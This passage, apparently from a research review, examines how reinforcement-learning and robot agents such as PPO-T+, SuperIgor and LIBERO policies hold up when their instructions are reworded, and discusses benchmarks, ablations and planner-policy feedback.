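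The judge should be a person who knows the game, or at least a different model from the planner. For achievements, a program could do part of the judging by checking the plan's steps against Crafter's list of required materials and tools. For localization, the judge could compare the object, target, direction and distance in the plan with those in the goal.

*Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) is a partial precedent that studies agents that use websites. It compares plans written as a list of subgoals, a checklist of requirements, pseudocode and a narrative on 158 hard tasks. It also measures whether an agent can ever complete a task separately from how consistently it does so. For example, if an agent tries three tasks five times each and succeeds only twice, both times on the same task, its ordinary success rate is 13%, but it has completed a third of the tasks at least once.

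The same distinction would be useful for PPO-T+, since new wording might make some goals impossible for the agent or make it less reliable on goals it can still achieve. CrafText already tests every instruction in 50 worlds, which is enough to tell these two effects apart for most goals. The policy would need no further training for this, although testing several separately trained copies would show whether they all respond to new wording the same way.

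## Do agents without a planner also fail when instructions are reworded?

PPO-T+ lost 22% of its success in CrafText when familiar goals were reworded. FiLM, which has no planner, lost 19%, so the planner may not be the main problem. In similar tests of many other agents without planners, many lost even more, but a few barely reacted to new wording, though not always because they understood it.

### The same situation in another format

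Szot and colleagues tested new wordings and new behaviours separately in 2023, before CrafText did. Their agent, LLaRP, uses a frozen language model in its policy, and reinforcement learning trains only the networks added to that model.

Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, trained the language model itself. They used PPO, the algorithm behind PPO-T and PPO-T+, in two text-based worlds. In BabyAI-Text the agent moves around a grid, and in TWC-Medium it does household tasks that take some common sense. At each step, the model receives a text $x$ containing the goal, the possible actions, what the agent observes and what it is carrying. The model then acts as the policy by comparing the probabilities it gives to the possible actions:

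$$\pi(a\mid x)=\frac{P(a\mid x)^{1/|a|}}{\sum_{a'}P(a'\mid x)^{1/|a'|}},$$

where $|a|$ is the number of word pieces in action $a$. The exponent stops long action names from losing just because they are long.

Aissi and colleagues wrote $x$ in four formats with the same information. The first puts each part on its own line, the second changes the order, the third uses tags like those on a web page, and the fourth is ordinary prose. They trained two models, with 78 million and 780 million parameters, only on the first format. Both models succeeded in over 90% of TWC-Medium episodes, up from at most 45% before training. With the prose format, success fell by about 30%. In BabyAI-Text, the format with tags lowered success by about as much.

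This is a broader change than a rewording, because the observations and the list of actions change format along with the goal. But it shows that a policy trained with reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the format of its text, even when the policy is a language model pretrained on text in many formats.

The models' internal representations help explain the loss. In the smaller model, the representations of two different situations in the same format had an average cosine similarity of 0.99, while those of the same situation in two formats averaged only 0.38. Both numbers were nearly the same before training, so PPO neither created nor fixed this problem. Training on all four formats made success more even across them, but it didn't reach the level of the best single format, and the similarity across formats stayed at 0.37.

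Aissi and colleagues then added a contrastive loss, a second training objective that makes representations of the same situation more similar across formats and representations of different situations less similar. The similarity across formats rose to 0.81. On a fifth format not used in training, the smaller model succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 77% after ordinary PPO on four formats. PPO-T and PPO-T+ can't improve their text embeddings in this way because their encoder is frozen.

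### Twenty-nine ways to reword a chore

Kim, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, tested changes to the instruction alone. They reworded 226 instructions from ALFWorld, a text-based household where the agent has to open drawers and cabinets to find things. The original instructions follow fixed templates, such as "put a book in sidetable". The new benchmark, ALFWorld-Para, changes the action in nine ways and the object names in two. With all the combinations, that makes 29 kinds of paraphrase and 6,554 instructions. Some examples are:

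| Change | Reworded instruction |
|---|---|
| Synonym for the action | "set a book in the sidetable" |
| Statement of a need | "I want a book inside the sidetable" |
| Question | "is the book in the sidetable yet?" |
| Hint | "the sidetable is currently missing a book" |
| Extra words for the objects | "put a hardcover book in the accent side table" |
| Synonyms for the objects | "put a novel in the end table" |

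Kim, Song and colleagues tested five prompted language models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. They also trained agents from the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5, using PPO or a newer algorithm (GRPO, GiGPO or StraTA). The prompted models lost 21% to 46% of their success when instructions were reworded, and the trained agents lost 32% to 52%. Of the trained agents, those using PPO lost the largest share at both sizes, 42% for the larger model and 52% for the smaller.

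Replacing the names of objects with synonyms reduced success the most. The table gives success rates in percent for the models with 7 billion parameters and for Mistral Small, the largest prompted model. Every column also includes rewordings of the action.

| Agent | Same object names | Extra words | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small, 24 billion parameters | 76.5 | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| Qwen2.5 before reinforcement learning | 22.5 | 19.7 | 4.4 |
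| PPO | 73.5 | 67.5 | 10.6 |
| GRPO | 68.4 | 66.2 | 19.7 |
| GiGPO | 89.2 | 86.8 | 12.1 |
| StraTA | 89.6 | 85.5 | 15.0 |

PPO raised success by 51 points when the objects kept their names, but by only 6 points when synonyms replaced those names. Most of what the agent learned seems to depend on the exact object names, as we would expect if the policy overfit its training text. The size of the drop also depends on the algorithm. PPO scored 86.0% on the original instructions and StraTA scored 92.1%, yet PPO lost more when the wording changed.

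Among rewordings of the action, questions and hints lowered performance most, because the agent has to work out that someone wants something done. Statements of need and polite requests lowered it little. In a second text world, ScienceWorld, rewording the action had almost no effect, while replacing object names with synonyms lowered the average score from 50.9 to 29.9.

Agents do worse with synonyms even though the models can usually match them to the original words. Given the full list of ALFWorld's object names, the 7-billion-parameter models picked the right match for a synonym almost 80% of the time, and reinforcement learning barely changed this. But when the right object was in view, trained agents took it in over 90% of cases if the instruction used its original name, and in only 20% to 56% if it used a synonym.

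Part of the difficulty is that the agent can't see the whole house. If the instruction mentions a novel and the agent finds an object labelled "book", there may still be one labelled "novel" in an unopened drawer. Kim, Song and colleagues wrote a program called BINDIntent that deals with this outside the agent. It finds the closest match among the objects seen so far and estimates the probability that nothing still hidden would match better,

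$$P_t=p_t^{\,k_t},$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that one unseen object is a worse match and $k_t$ is the number of places left to search. With $p_t=0.9$, the estimate is 0.59 when five places remain and 0.9 when one remains. As the estimate rises, the program becomes more likely to replace the synonym with the label, so that "novel" becomes "book" in the agent's instruction.

With this change and no further training, the GiGPO agent's success on synonyms rose from 12.1% to 57.6%. This is good evidence that the unfamiliar names caused much of the failure. However, replacing each name immediately with the closest object in view lowered the agent's success on instructions with the original object names from 89.2% to 62.5%.

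### One sentence per task

Most of the other evidence comes from robots that learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by trial and error with rewards. Their results can't show how reinforcement learning affects a policy, but they can show whether rewording makes agents without a planner fail. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks divided into four suites of ten. Each task has one instruction, worded identically in training and testing, whereas CrafText agents train on five or six sentences per goal.

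Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-Para*, reworded the instructions of one suite, LIBERO-Goal, in 43 ways. All ten tasks in this suite start from the same scene, so only the instruction can tell the robot what to do. The robots had no further training on the 4,092 new sentences. Their success rates in percent were:

| Policy | Original instructions | Reworded instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8 | 76.0 |
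| VLA-Adapter | 98.2 | 46.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on LIBERO-Goal | 97.9 | 64.7 |
| X-VLA | 97.8 | 62.1 |
| π0.5 | 97.6 | 71.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on mixed data | 96.1 | 63.7 |
| π0.5, training only its action module | 78.6 | 39.1 |

The five policies that started above 97% success fell to between 46% and 76%. As in ALFWorld, most of the drop came from changes to object names, such as "cooktop" for "stove". The last row suggests that keeping a pretrained language component without further training doesn't make a policy robust, since the version of π0.5 that did this lost half its success, while the fully trained version lost about a quarter.

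In 80% to 96% of the failures, the robot's path diverged from the path for the correct task, so it wasn't simply mishandling the right object. A robot without a separate planner can therefore make what looks like a planning mistake, because its policy still has to work out which task the sentence describes.

A plain success rate can also hide how easy the surviving cases were. Kim, Kim and colleagues measured the distance between an original sentence and its rewording as

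$$1-\tfrac{1}{2}(S_K+S_T),$$

where $S_K$ is the similarity of the important words and $S_T$ the similarity of the grammar. They then gave more credit for success on distant rewordings. VLA-Adapter's score fell a further 22% and π0.5's only 8%, so VLA-Adapter had succeeded mostly on the easier sentences.

Rewording can therefore cause losses as large as PPO-T+'s, or larger, in agents without a planner. This doesn't rule out the planner as a cause of the losses in CrafText, where the agents trained on more varied sentences and a planner could add problems of its own.

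*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* tested whether combining a policy's answers to several rewordings helps, using OpenVLA, an older robot policy with 7 billion parameters, on the LIBERO-Spatial suite. The policy succeeded 85.6% of the time with the training sentence and 47.6% with a paraphrase. When the policy proposed an action for each of three paraphrases at every step and the robot took the one closest to the other two, the success rate was still only 53.2%.

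The paper explains this by writing the action for paraphrase $k$ as $a^\star+b_k+\varepsilon_k$, where $a^\star$ is a correct action, $b_k$ a systematic error from that wording and $\varepsilon_k$ random noise. If we average $K$ such actions, the expected squared error is

$$\Big\lVert\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k\Big\rVert^2+\tfrac{1}{K^2}\sum_k\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon_k\rVert^2.$$

Averaging over more paraphrases reduces the noise, but it reduces systematic errors only if they cancel out. If every paraphrase pushes the robot in a similar wrong direction, the average does too. The same could happen to PPO-T+ if GPT-4 wrote it several plans that were all unfamiliar.

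### When a robot hardly reacts

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *LIBERO-Plus*, a benchmark that changes seven features of LIBERO tasks, including the camera, the lighting and the language. They found that changing the language had little effect on the robots, many of which carried on even when the instruction was blank. They concluded that policies trained this way "degenerate into vision-action models", meaning that the robots act on what they see and ignore the instruction.

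Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran the same six policies on both tests, with three runs for each. Two of the policies, FastWAM and Cosmos Policy, also make use of video prediction. The success rates in percent were:

| Policy | Language changes in LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 91.1 | 82.2 |
| Cosmos Policy | 89.1 | 70.5 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 89.0 | 75.7 |
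| π0.5 | 86.0 | 71.3 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 83.9 | 74.3 |
| FastWAM | 67.0 | 51.2 |
| Average | 84.3 | 70.9 |

The LIBERO-Para results for π0.5 and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 are within half a point of the original ones, so those losses seem reproducible. But the two tests rank the policies differently, with Cosmos Policy second on one and fifth on the other. The rank correlation between the tests is 0.60, where 1 means the orderings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Six policies are too few to conclude much from this number, and only the runs of π0.5, GR00T-N1.7 and FastWAM met Wang and colleagues' strictest standard for reproducing a published set-up.

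Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tasks. LIBERO-Para uses only LIBERO-Goal, while LIBERO-Plus averages over all four suites. In the preprint *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), OpenVLA-OFT scored 99.0% on LIBERO-Object after language changes but only 53.2% on LIBERO-Goal, lower than its 64.7% on LIBERO-Para. On both benchmarks, rewording hurts this policy when the instruction is the only clue to the task, but LIBERO-Plus's four-suite average hides this effect.

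The older OpenVLA is an exception to the claim that robots ignore language. It scored between 21% and 28% on every suite after language changes in LIBERO-Plus.

### How much of the score needs the instruction?

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses a wrong-instruction test to tell whether a robot with a steady score understands the new wording or just ignores the instruction. The robot gets the training sentence for another task in the same suite, while the scene and the definition of success stay the same. If the robot still completes the original task, it didn't need the right instruction. The share of success that depends on the instruction is

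$$\text{reliance}=\frac{s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{wrong}}}{s_{\text{correct}}},$$

where each $s$ is a success rate. The table compares reliance with the change in success, in percentage points, when the robot gets one paraphrase.

| Policy | Suite | Reliance | Change after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | all four | 97% to 100% | −15.6 to −38.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100% | −10.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 2% | no clear change |
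| π0.5 | Goal | 100% | −7.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 67% | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Long | 39% | no clear change |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 27% | no clear change |

OpenVLA-OFT's result on LIBERO-Object is misleading evidence of robustness. The tasks involve fetching different groceries, but when the instruction names the wrong item, the robot still fetches the original one 96% of the time because the scene shows which item the task requires. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene doesn't show which task is required, the same robot never completes the original task after a wrong instruction.

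Low reliance also limits how much a paraphrase can cost. As long as a paraphrase works at least as well as a wrong instruction,

$$s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{reworded}}\le s_{\text{correct}}-s_{\text{wrong}}=\text{reliance}\times s_{\text{correct}}.$$

For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Object, that is about two points, so a rewording test on this suite could hardly have shown a large loss, no matter how badly the robot handles language.

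However, a policy can rely heavily on its instructions and still lose little when they are reworded. On LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 depend completely on the instruction but lose only 10% and 7% of their success, compared with 48% for OpenVLA. These two policies do follow most of the reworded instructions. These paraphrases kept the names of objects, which probably explains why OpenVLA-OFT lost 10.4 points here and 33.2 on LIBERO-Para.

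Even with the object names unchanged, some rewordings are much harder than others. Replacing individual words lowered OpenVLA's score on LIBERO-Spatial by 14.8 points, and restructuring the sentence lowered it by 48.0. One of the researchers judged that 78 of the 240 paraphrases changed the task, but leaving these out made little difference to the measured losses, so faulty paraphrases don't explain them.

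A wrong instruction can mislead a robot that would have succeeded without a useful one, so testing with wrong instructions may overstate the robot's reliance on language. Vague commands avoid some of this problem. *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) replaced every instruction with a vague command such as "do something", and π0.5 still completed 56.2% of LIBERO-Object tasks. The reliance figure above implies only about 32% after a wrong instruction. On LIBERO-Spatial, π0.5 did worse with vague commands (47.8%) than with wrong instructions (about 72%). All ten Spatial tasks involve putting a black bowl on a plate, so even a wrong instruction describes most of the task.

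The same paper shows that a rise in robustness can be misleading. A method called Residual Affordance Steering raised the π0 policy's success rate on LIBERO-Object from 43.4% to 96.2% under the vague command. The command doesn't name an object, so the robot can only have identified it from the scene. On LIBERO-Goal, success rose only from 2.2% to 5.4%.

*Dismantling the Illusion of Vision-Language-Action Models Competence via Explicit Distributional Shifts* describes the same problem as "spurious invariance to semantic changes".

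Training on varied phrasings can make an agent robust to rewording without teaching it to ignore the instruction. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* trained OpenVLA further on the LIBERO-Spatial demonstrations, using 210 phrasings of the ten tasks. The 38.0-point loss from rewording disappeared, even on phrasings that weren't in the training data. A control with the same amount of extra training on the original sentences still lost 32.0 points. When given a wrong instruction, the retrained robot completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.4% before the extra training, so it still depended on the instruction about as much as before.

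### A companion test for plans

A plan-conditioned agent may also keep its score when an instruction is reworded because the planner writes the same plan for both wordings. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a robot whose planner absorbs rephrasings of the instruction, so they never reach the module that moves the arm. In such a system, a steady score can show that the planner is consistent without showing that the policy follows the plan.

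A rewording test therefore needs a companion test in which the goal changes and the scene does not. In CrafText, a researcher could tell an agent to place a table to the left of a lake, then restart it on the same map and tell it to place the table to the right. The test should check both goals after the change. Success on the old goal would show how often the agent reaches it without being told to, and success on the new goal would show whether the agent can follow the instruction.

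| Success after rewording | Success after changing the goal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stays high | High on the new goal, low on the old | The agent follows the text in either wording |
| Stays high | Low on the new goal, high on the old | The agent largely ignores the text |
| Falls | High on the new goal, low on the old | The agent follows familiar text but not the new wording |

Neither goal in a pair should be a step towards the other. An agent told to make a stone pickaxe will place a table on the way, so placing a table wouldn't mean that it had ignored the instruction. Changes of direction or distance avoid this problem. The agent should also have practised the new goal, or a failure could simply reflect a missing skill.

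Researchers could give PPO-T+ a training plan saved for a different goal, which would keep the planner out of the test. The result would help interpret the agent's localization score, which was 0.30 both in training and after rewording. If the agent still scored 0.25 on the old goal with the swapped plan, a reworded plan that worked no worse than that could lower its score by at most 0.05, so the unchanged 0.30 would be weak evidence that the policy could use GPT-4's plans for the reworded instructions. If it scored 0.02 with the swapped plan, the same 0.30 would be good evidence that it could.

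## Does training the planner and the agent together preserve the benefit under rewording?

GPT-4 wrote the plans for PPO-T+ without feedback on which ones the policy could follow. When Volovikova and colleagues reworded familiar CrafText goals, the agent's success rate fell from 0.45 to 0.35. PPO-T+ still had the best score on new combinations, 0.28. SuperIgor, which the same group published in July 2026, adds that feedback. After two rounds of training, it scored 0.21 on combinations of goals it had practised and 0.20 on the same combinations in new words.

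Volovikova and colleagues conclude that SuperIgor is robust to paraphrasing. The result is promising, but the feedback probably isn't the main reason for it, because SuperIgor also kept its score under paraphrasing after the first round, when the policy had trained only on plans written before any feedback. A more likely explanation is that its planner gives each subtask the same name every time.

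### From one sentence to a plan

One instruction in the SuperIgor experiments is "Forge a stone pickaxe and mine coal." IGOR, the group's earlier system, could only translate such an instruction into subtasks from a fixed list. Volovikova and colleagues found that it did well within that list, outscoring Dynalang on 19 of Crafter's 22 subtasks. SuperIgor's planner, the open language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, has to create its own list.

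This list, the *subtask bank*, is empty at first. Qwen goes through the training instructions and names the subtasks that each one directly asks for. Its prompt includes the bank as it stands, to encourage Qwen to reuse an existing name such as "collect coal" instead of adding "mine coal" as a second name for the same thing. Any subtask that isn't in the bank yet goes in. For the example, Qwen might name "make stone pickaxe" and "collect coal". (These names are simplified. In the planner's prompt, steps look like lines of code, such as `gather_resource(resource_type = wood)`.)

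The next stage finds out what each subtask depends on. For every subtask in the bank, SuperIgor asks Qwen repeatedly which other subtasks it requires. Language models don't always give the same answer, so a link has to come up often enough to be kept. If Qwen names "collect stone" as a requirement for the stone pickaxe in $k$ of $N$ answers, the share is $\hat p=k/N$, and SuperIgor computes the lower end of the Wilson confidence interval,

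$$L=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2N}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}+\dfrac{z^2}{4N^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{N}},$$

where $z$ is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It keeps the link if $L$ reaches a chosen threshold. The bound is stricter than the plain share when there are few answers:

| Answers that name "collect stone" | Share | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
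| 90 of 100 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

For example, nine answers out of ten would meet a threshold of 0.5, but three out of three would not. SuperIgor queries Qwen in two passes. In the first, Qwen can choose any subtask in the bank, and in the second it can choose only from those it has already named.

The bound measures how consistently Qwen gives an answer, not whether the answer is true of the game, so a link that Qwen gets wrong in the same way every time passes easily. Nobody corrects the links by hand, and Volovikova and colleagues acknowledge that they can be redundant, inconsistent, or circular, with two subtasks each requiring the other.

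To build the plan, SuperIgor starts from the two goal subtasks and adds everything they require, everything those subtasks require, and so on. It then sorts the result so that each subtask comes after its prerequisites. With correct links, the plan could be:

1. collect wood
2. place table
3. make wood pickaxe
4. collect stone
5. collect coal
6. make stone pickaxe

Coal could also come last, since the sorting only has to put each subtask after its prerequisites. The agent needs wood at three points, but "collect wood" appears once because the procedure merges repeated subtasks. The policy therefore has to learn how much wood to gather. The worked example in the planner's prompt avoids this by listing four separate wood steps for a single wood pickaxe.

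SuperIgor then fine-tunes Qwen on the finished plans, so that the model can write a plan directly from an instruction. The policy trains on up to 20 alternative plans for each instruction.

### Training the policy, then the planner

The policy works on one subtask at a time and chooses DONE to move on to the next. It should choose DONE for "collect coal" when coal appears in the inventory, and for a drinking subtask when the player's water level has gone up. The network has no memory unit in the version that Volovikova and colleagues describe, so each subtask has to make sense on its own, and the planner's prompt includes this as a rule.

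Training starts with one-step plans and then adds, one at a time, subtasks the agent hasn't mastered. In the example, the agent would practise collecting wood until it succeeded more than 70% of the time before moving on to placing a table. The researchers tried thresholds between 50% and 90%, and 70% worked best. They suspect that a lower threshold moves the agent on before its skills are reliable, while a higher one keeps it on the basics too long.

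Once the policy has trained, SuperIgor runs it several times with each plan and records the average success rate. Plans for the pickaxe and coal instruction succeeded in 68% to 86% of attempts. The scores then go back to the planner through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes two plans for the same instruction $q$ and lowers the loss

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log\pi(x^{+}\mid q)-\log\pi(x^{-}\mid q)\big]\Big)$$

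by making the more successful plan, $x^{+}$, more probable compared with the less successful one, $x^{-}$. Here $\pi$ is the planner's probability of writing a plan, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference.

Over successive updates, the plan with 86% success rose to the top of the planner's ranking, while plans with success rates near 68% stayed at the bottom. The planner then supplies plans for another round of policy training. The main experiment has two of these rounds, or cycles, of 2.5 billion game steps each. Together they take about 120 hours of policy training on one A100 graphics processor and 32 hours of work on the language model.

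### A stricter test

The instructions come from FOCUS, a dataset of single and combined goals for the CrafText world. It has none of CrafText's placement or building puzzles, so every goal resembles CrafText's achievements, the category in which rewording hurt PPO-T+ the most. The examples below show how the two tests differ.

| Set | Example |
|---|---|
| Training combination | "Consume beef and create a stone pickaxe." |
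| Rewording test | "Eat steak and forge a stone pickaxe." |
| New-combination test | "Consume beef and forge a stone blade." |

In the new-combination test, the agent has practised eating beef and making a stone sword, but never both in one instruction. Some of these instructions are also reworded, for example as "Eat cow meat and create a sword from stone."

An agent told to eat beef fails if it also triggers an achievement unrelated to the instruction. It must also choose DONE when it finishes. The baselines must follow the DONE rule too, although Volovikova and colleagues tested a more lenient version that ends the episode automatically.

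Under these rules, an agent that ignores the text and follows one routine succeeds only when the instruction happens to match that routine. This may be why the scores are so much lower than in CrafText, where PPO-T reached 0.55 on the achievements. The instruction-conditioned agents here reach only 0.10 to 0.19 on single goals, after at least five times as many training steps. The new DONE rule probably accounts for part of the gap, so the gap alone doesn't show how much PPO-T relied on a routine.

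A steady score after rewording is therefore better evidence here than in CrafText, because an agent that ignored the text would usually score close to zero even before the rewording.

### The score hardly changes

The chart that compares SuperIgor with the baselines gives these success rates:

| | Training combinations | Same combinations, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| First cycle | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Second cycle | 0.21 | 0.20 |

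In CrafText, PPO-T+ kept 69% of its success on achievements when the goals were reworded. If SuperIgor had kept the same share, it would have scored about 0.14 in the second cycle instead of 0.20. This difference is large enough to take seriously, even though the scores are low.

Low scores limit what the test can show. SuperIgor completed about a fifth of its attempts overall, but plans for the pickaxe and coal instruction succeeded at least two thirds of the time, so it must have failed almost completely on many others. In a separate comparison on validation instructions, 166 remained unsolved even with the best planner. Rewording can't lower the score on an instruction the agent always fails. The steady average therefore shows only that new wording did little harm to the combinations the agent could already manage, which may be the ones with the simplest vocabulary.

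On the other hand, long plans make even a small loss easier to notice. Suppose a combination takes six subtasks and each succeeds independently with the same probability. An overall success rate of 0.21 then means about 0.77 for each subtask, because

$$0.77^6\approx 0.21.$$

If new wording lowered each subtask's success rate to 0.72, the whole plan's success rate would be 0.14. Real plans differ in length and their steps aren't independent, but a large loss on every step would be hard to reconcile with 0.20.

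The rewordings may also be easier than the ones in CrafText. "Eat steak" is a plain way to say "consume beef", and the word "forge" already appears in the training examples. Some of CrafText's test sentences are much more ornate. FOCUS training also includes a paraphrase of each instruction, but this can't explain much of the difference from PPO-T+, which was trained on five or six sentences per goal and whose performance still fell a lot under rewording.

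A baseline on the same test would show how hard the new wording is. The natural choice is PPO-T+, which was also included in the SuperIgor experiments. SuperIgor's 0.20 would be impressive if PPO-T+ had lost a third of its success on these sentences, but if PPO-T+ had lost nothing, the test would just be easy. Volovikova and colleagues don't discuss PPO-T+'s scores when they discuss the results. They compare SuperIgor with instruction-conditioned agents and with agents that use plans written by people. The instruction-conditioned agents reach only about 0.08 on training combinations, so their rewording scores would be of little use here.

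In the first cycle, the policy had trained only on plans that Qwen wrote before it received any feedback, and rewording still did no visible harm. The scores of 0.07 and 0.09 are too low to count for much by themselves. But if feedback from joint training were what protected SuperIgor from new wording, we would expect rewording to lower the score in the first cycle and to lower it less in the second, and there is no sign of that.

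### The same name every time

Shared subtask names offer a simple explanation. If Qwen writes the subtask "eat cow" in the same words for both "eat steak" and "consume beef", the policy receives the same embedding for both, so the rewording doesn't change its input.

In SuperIgor, an unusual name affects only one step, and the fine-tuned planner has learned to take its steps from the bank. PPO-T+ has neither protection, because GPT-4 can choose most of its own wording and a change to any step changes the policy's entire text input.

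A close fit to the training text may have greatly reduced the performance of PPO-T+ and FiLM in CrafText, but it may be less of a problem for SuperIgor. SuperIgor's policy could depend just as much on the exact text "collect coal" without performing worse, as long as the planner always words that step the same way.

Training on up to 20 plans per instruction could also help. If a reworded instruction produces a plan with its steps in a different order, the policy was probably trained on similar orders. Volovikova and colleagues credit this variety for the agent's results on new combinations, and the same reasoning applies to rewording.

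No experiment separates these causes. SuperIgor differs from PPO-T+ in its planner, vocabulary, stepwise input, curriculum, number of plans and use of feedback. None of the ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, includes the rewording test. Counting how often two wordings of a combination lead to the same list of subtasks would be a direct check. If they nearly always do, the shared names would be enough to explain the steady score.

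### When the planner invents too many names

The best evidence that names matter comes from planners that failed to keep them consistent. Volovikova and colleagues listed the 23 subtasks involved in about 50 validation instructions and compared them with the subtasks that four language models had produced. In the table that reports the quality of the models' lists, lower numbers are better.

| Planner | Redundant or synonymous subtasks | Missing subtasks | Subtasks that match nothing |
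|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 59 | 2 | 9 |
| Phi-4 | 25 | 8 | 6 |
| CodeGemma | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Qwen | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Mistral and Qwen each missed only two subtasks, so Mistral seems to have identified about as much of what the instructions involve as Qwen did. But Mistral kept producing new names for the same things, even though its prompt specified which subtasks to use.

The stage that aligns the planner with the agent brought no measurable benefit for Mistral, Phi-4 or a third model, gpt-oss-20b. Volovikova and colleagues explain that the plans used so many synonyms that the policy had more different texts to learn than if it had received the instructions directly. They considered it impractical to run the full method with these models, so there are no final agent scores to show how much the synonyms reduce performance.

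Having several names for the same subtask would hurt training. If Mistral's 59 extra names were spread evenly over the 21 subtasks it found, each subtask would have almost four names. The policy would have to learn each name separately, with about a quarter of the practice. The curriculum would also be slower, because an agent that had mastered "collect wood" would have to learn "gather logs" from scratch.

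Synonyms could even remove prerequisites from a plan. Suppose all ten of Mistral's answers list wood as a prerequisite for a table, but five use "collect wood" and the other five use "gather logs". Each link then has a lower bound of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.5, SuperIgor would drop both, leaving a plan in which the agent places a table without first getting wood. This is only a possible failure, and it wouldn't happen if every answer included both names.

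A large number of names isn't always harmful. The kitchen robots that trained on several phrasings of each step had a smaller drop in success when the steps were reworded, and they also did better with the original steps. But those robots learned from demonstrations, which show the right movements for every phrasing. SuperIgor's policy has to discover what each name means from a reward that comes only at the end, so every extra name makes learning harder.

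Mistral's list also had nine subtasks that matched nothing, so synonyms may not be its only problem. The counts are also approximate, because the researchers matched names by cosine similarity, which can rate different subtasks as similar and synonyms as dissimilar. Still, inconsistent naming is the most plausible main cause, because Mistral and Qwen differ greatly in redundant names but very little in missing subtasks.

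CodeGemma had as few synonyms as Qwen but missed more subtasks, so having few synonyms isn't enough by itself. Another ablation changed the language model that wrote both the prerequisites and the plans. With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, the success rate on the training set was only 0.14. Qwen models reached 0.22 with 7 billion parameters, 0.35 with 14 billion and 0.43 with 32 billion. NextCoder, a 32-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, reached 0.26. Larger Qwen models did better than smaller ones, but the 14-billion Qwen model beat NextCoder with less than half the parameters.

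### What the feedback improves

Joint training does have measurable benefits, mostly in learning and in new combinations. The table that removes one component at a time gives success on single training goals:

| Version | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Full SuperIgor | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| No prerequisite structure | 0.06 | – |
| No curriculum | 0.08 | – |
| No feedback to the planner | 0.34 | 0.39 |
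| No fine-tuning on the first plans | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Without the prerequisite structure or the curriculum, the agent learns very little. Volovikova and colleagues point out that the curriculum relies on the prerequisites to determine what should come first. In another experiment, good plans didn't help much without the curriculum. After 10 billion steps, agents trained on plans written by people had mastered 14 subtasks with the curriculum and only 5 without it. Agents trained on Qwen's first plans mastered 12 with the curriculum, so on this measure Qwen's plans were nearly as good as people's.

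The ablation doesn't show how much of the fall from 0.35 to 0.06 comes from losing shared names. An agent without the structure may lack necessary steps as well as consistent names, and the missing steps could cause the whole drop.

Feedback hardly matters in the first cycle because the planner hasn't received any when that policy trains. In the second cycle, success is 0.45 with feedback and 0.39 without it. Success still rises by 0.05 between the cycles without feedback, so about half of SuperIgor's improvement seems to come from more practice.

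In the last row, success unexpectedly falls from 0.25 to 0.13 with more training. The planner in this version gets feedback without first learning to copy plans built from the subtask bank. The feedback may have shifted the planner towards new names or step sizes between cycles, so that the policy had to start learning again. DPO teaches a planner which of two plans is better, but doesn't require it to keep the names the same. Whatever the reason for the fall, feedback alone doesn't guarantee that the planner and policy will work well together.

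A fairer test of feedback gives all versions the same amount of policy training. The table for this comparison reports success after 5 billion steps:

| Version | Training combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| No feedback, but weaker plans removed | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Full SuperIgor | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Feedback raises success on new combinations from 0.11 to 0.17. Removing plans with poor results raises the training score almost as much but doesn't improve success on new combinations. Volovikova and colleagues suggest that the policy then overfits to a narrower set of plans. DPO changes the planner itself, so whatever the planner learns about good plans can carry over to instructions it hasn't seen.

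The versions trained for the same number of game steps but not quite the same computing time, because the feedback requires extra language-model computation. That difference probably doesn't explain the gain, since the version without feedback levelled off at a success rate of 0.30 to 0.31 even when trained for up to 15 billion steps. The researchers don't give a margin of error for new combinations. For single goals, they report 0.44 with a margin of 0.02 in a separate table. If new combinations vary by a similar amount, a gain of 0.06 is unlikely to be luck.

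The way the planner uses the scores seems to matter less. On the validation instructions, the success rate was 0.11 with the pretrained planner, 0.21 after DPO, and 0.18 after GRPO, which uses the success rates themselves as rewards. Volovikova and colleagues argue that success rates vary too much between instructions to be a good signal. That can only be part of the explanation, because GRPO normally compares several answers to the same prompt, which should cancel most of that variation.

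### Plans written by people

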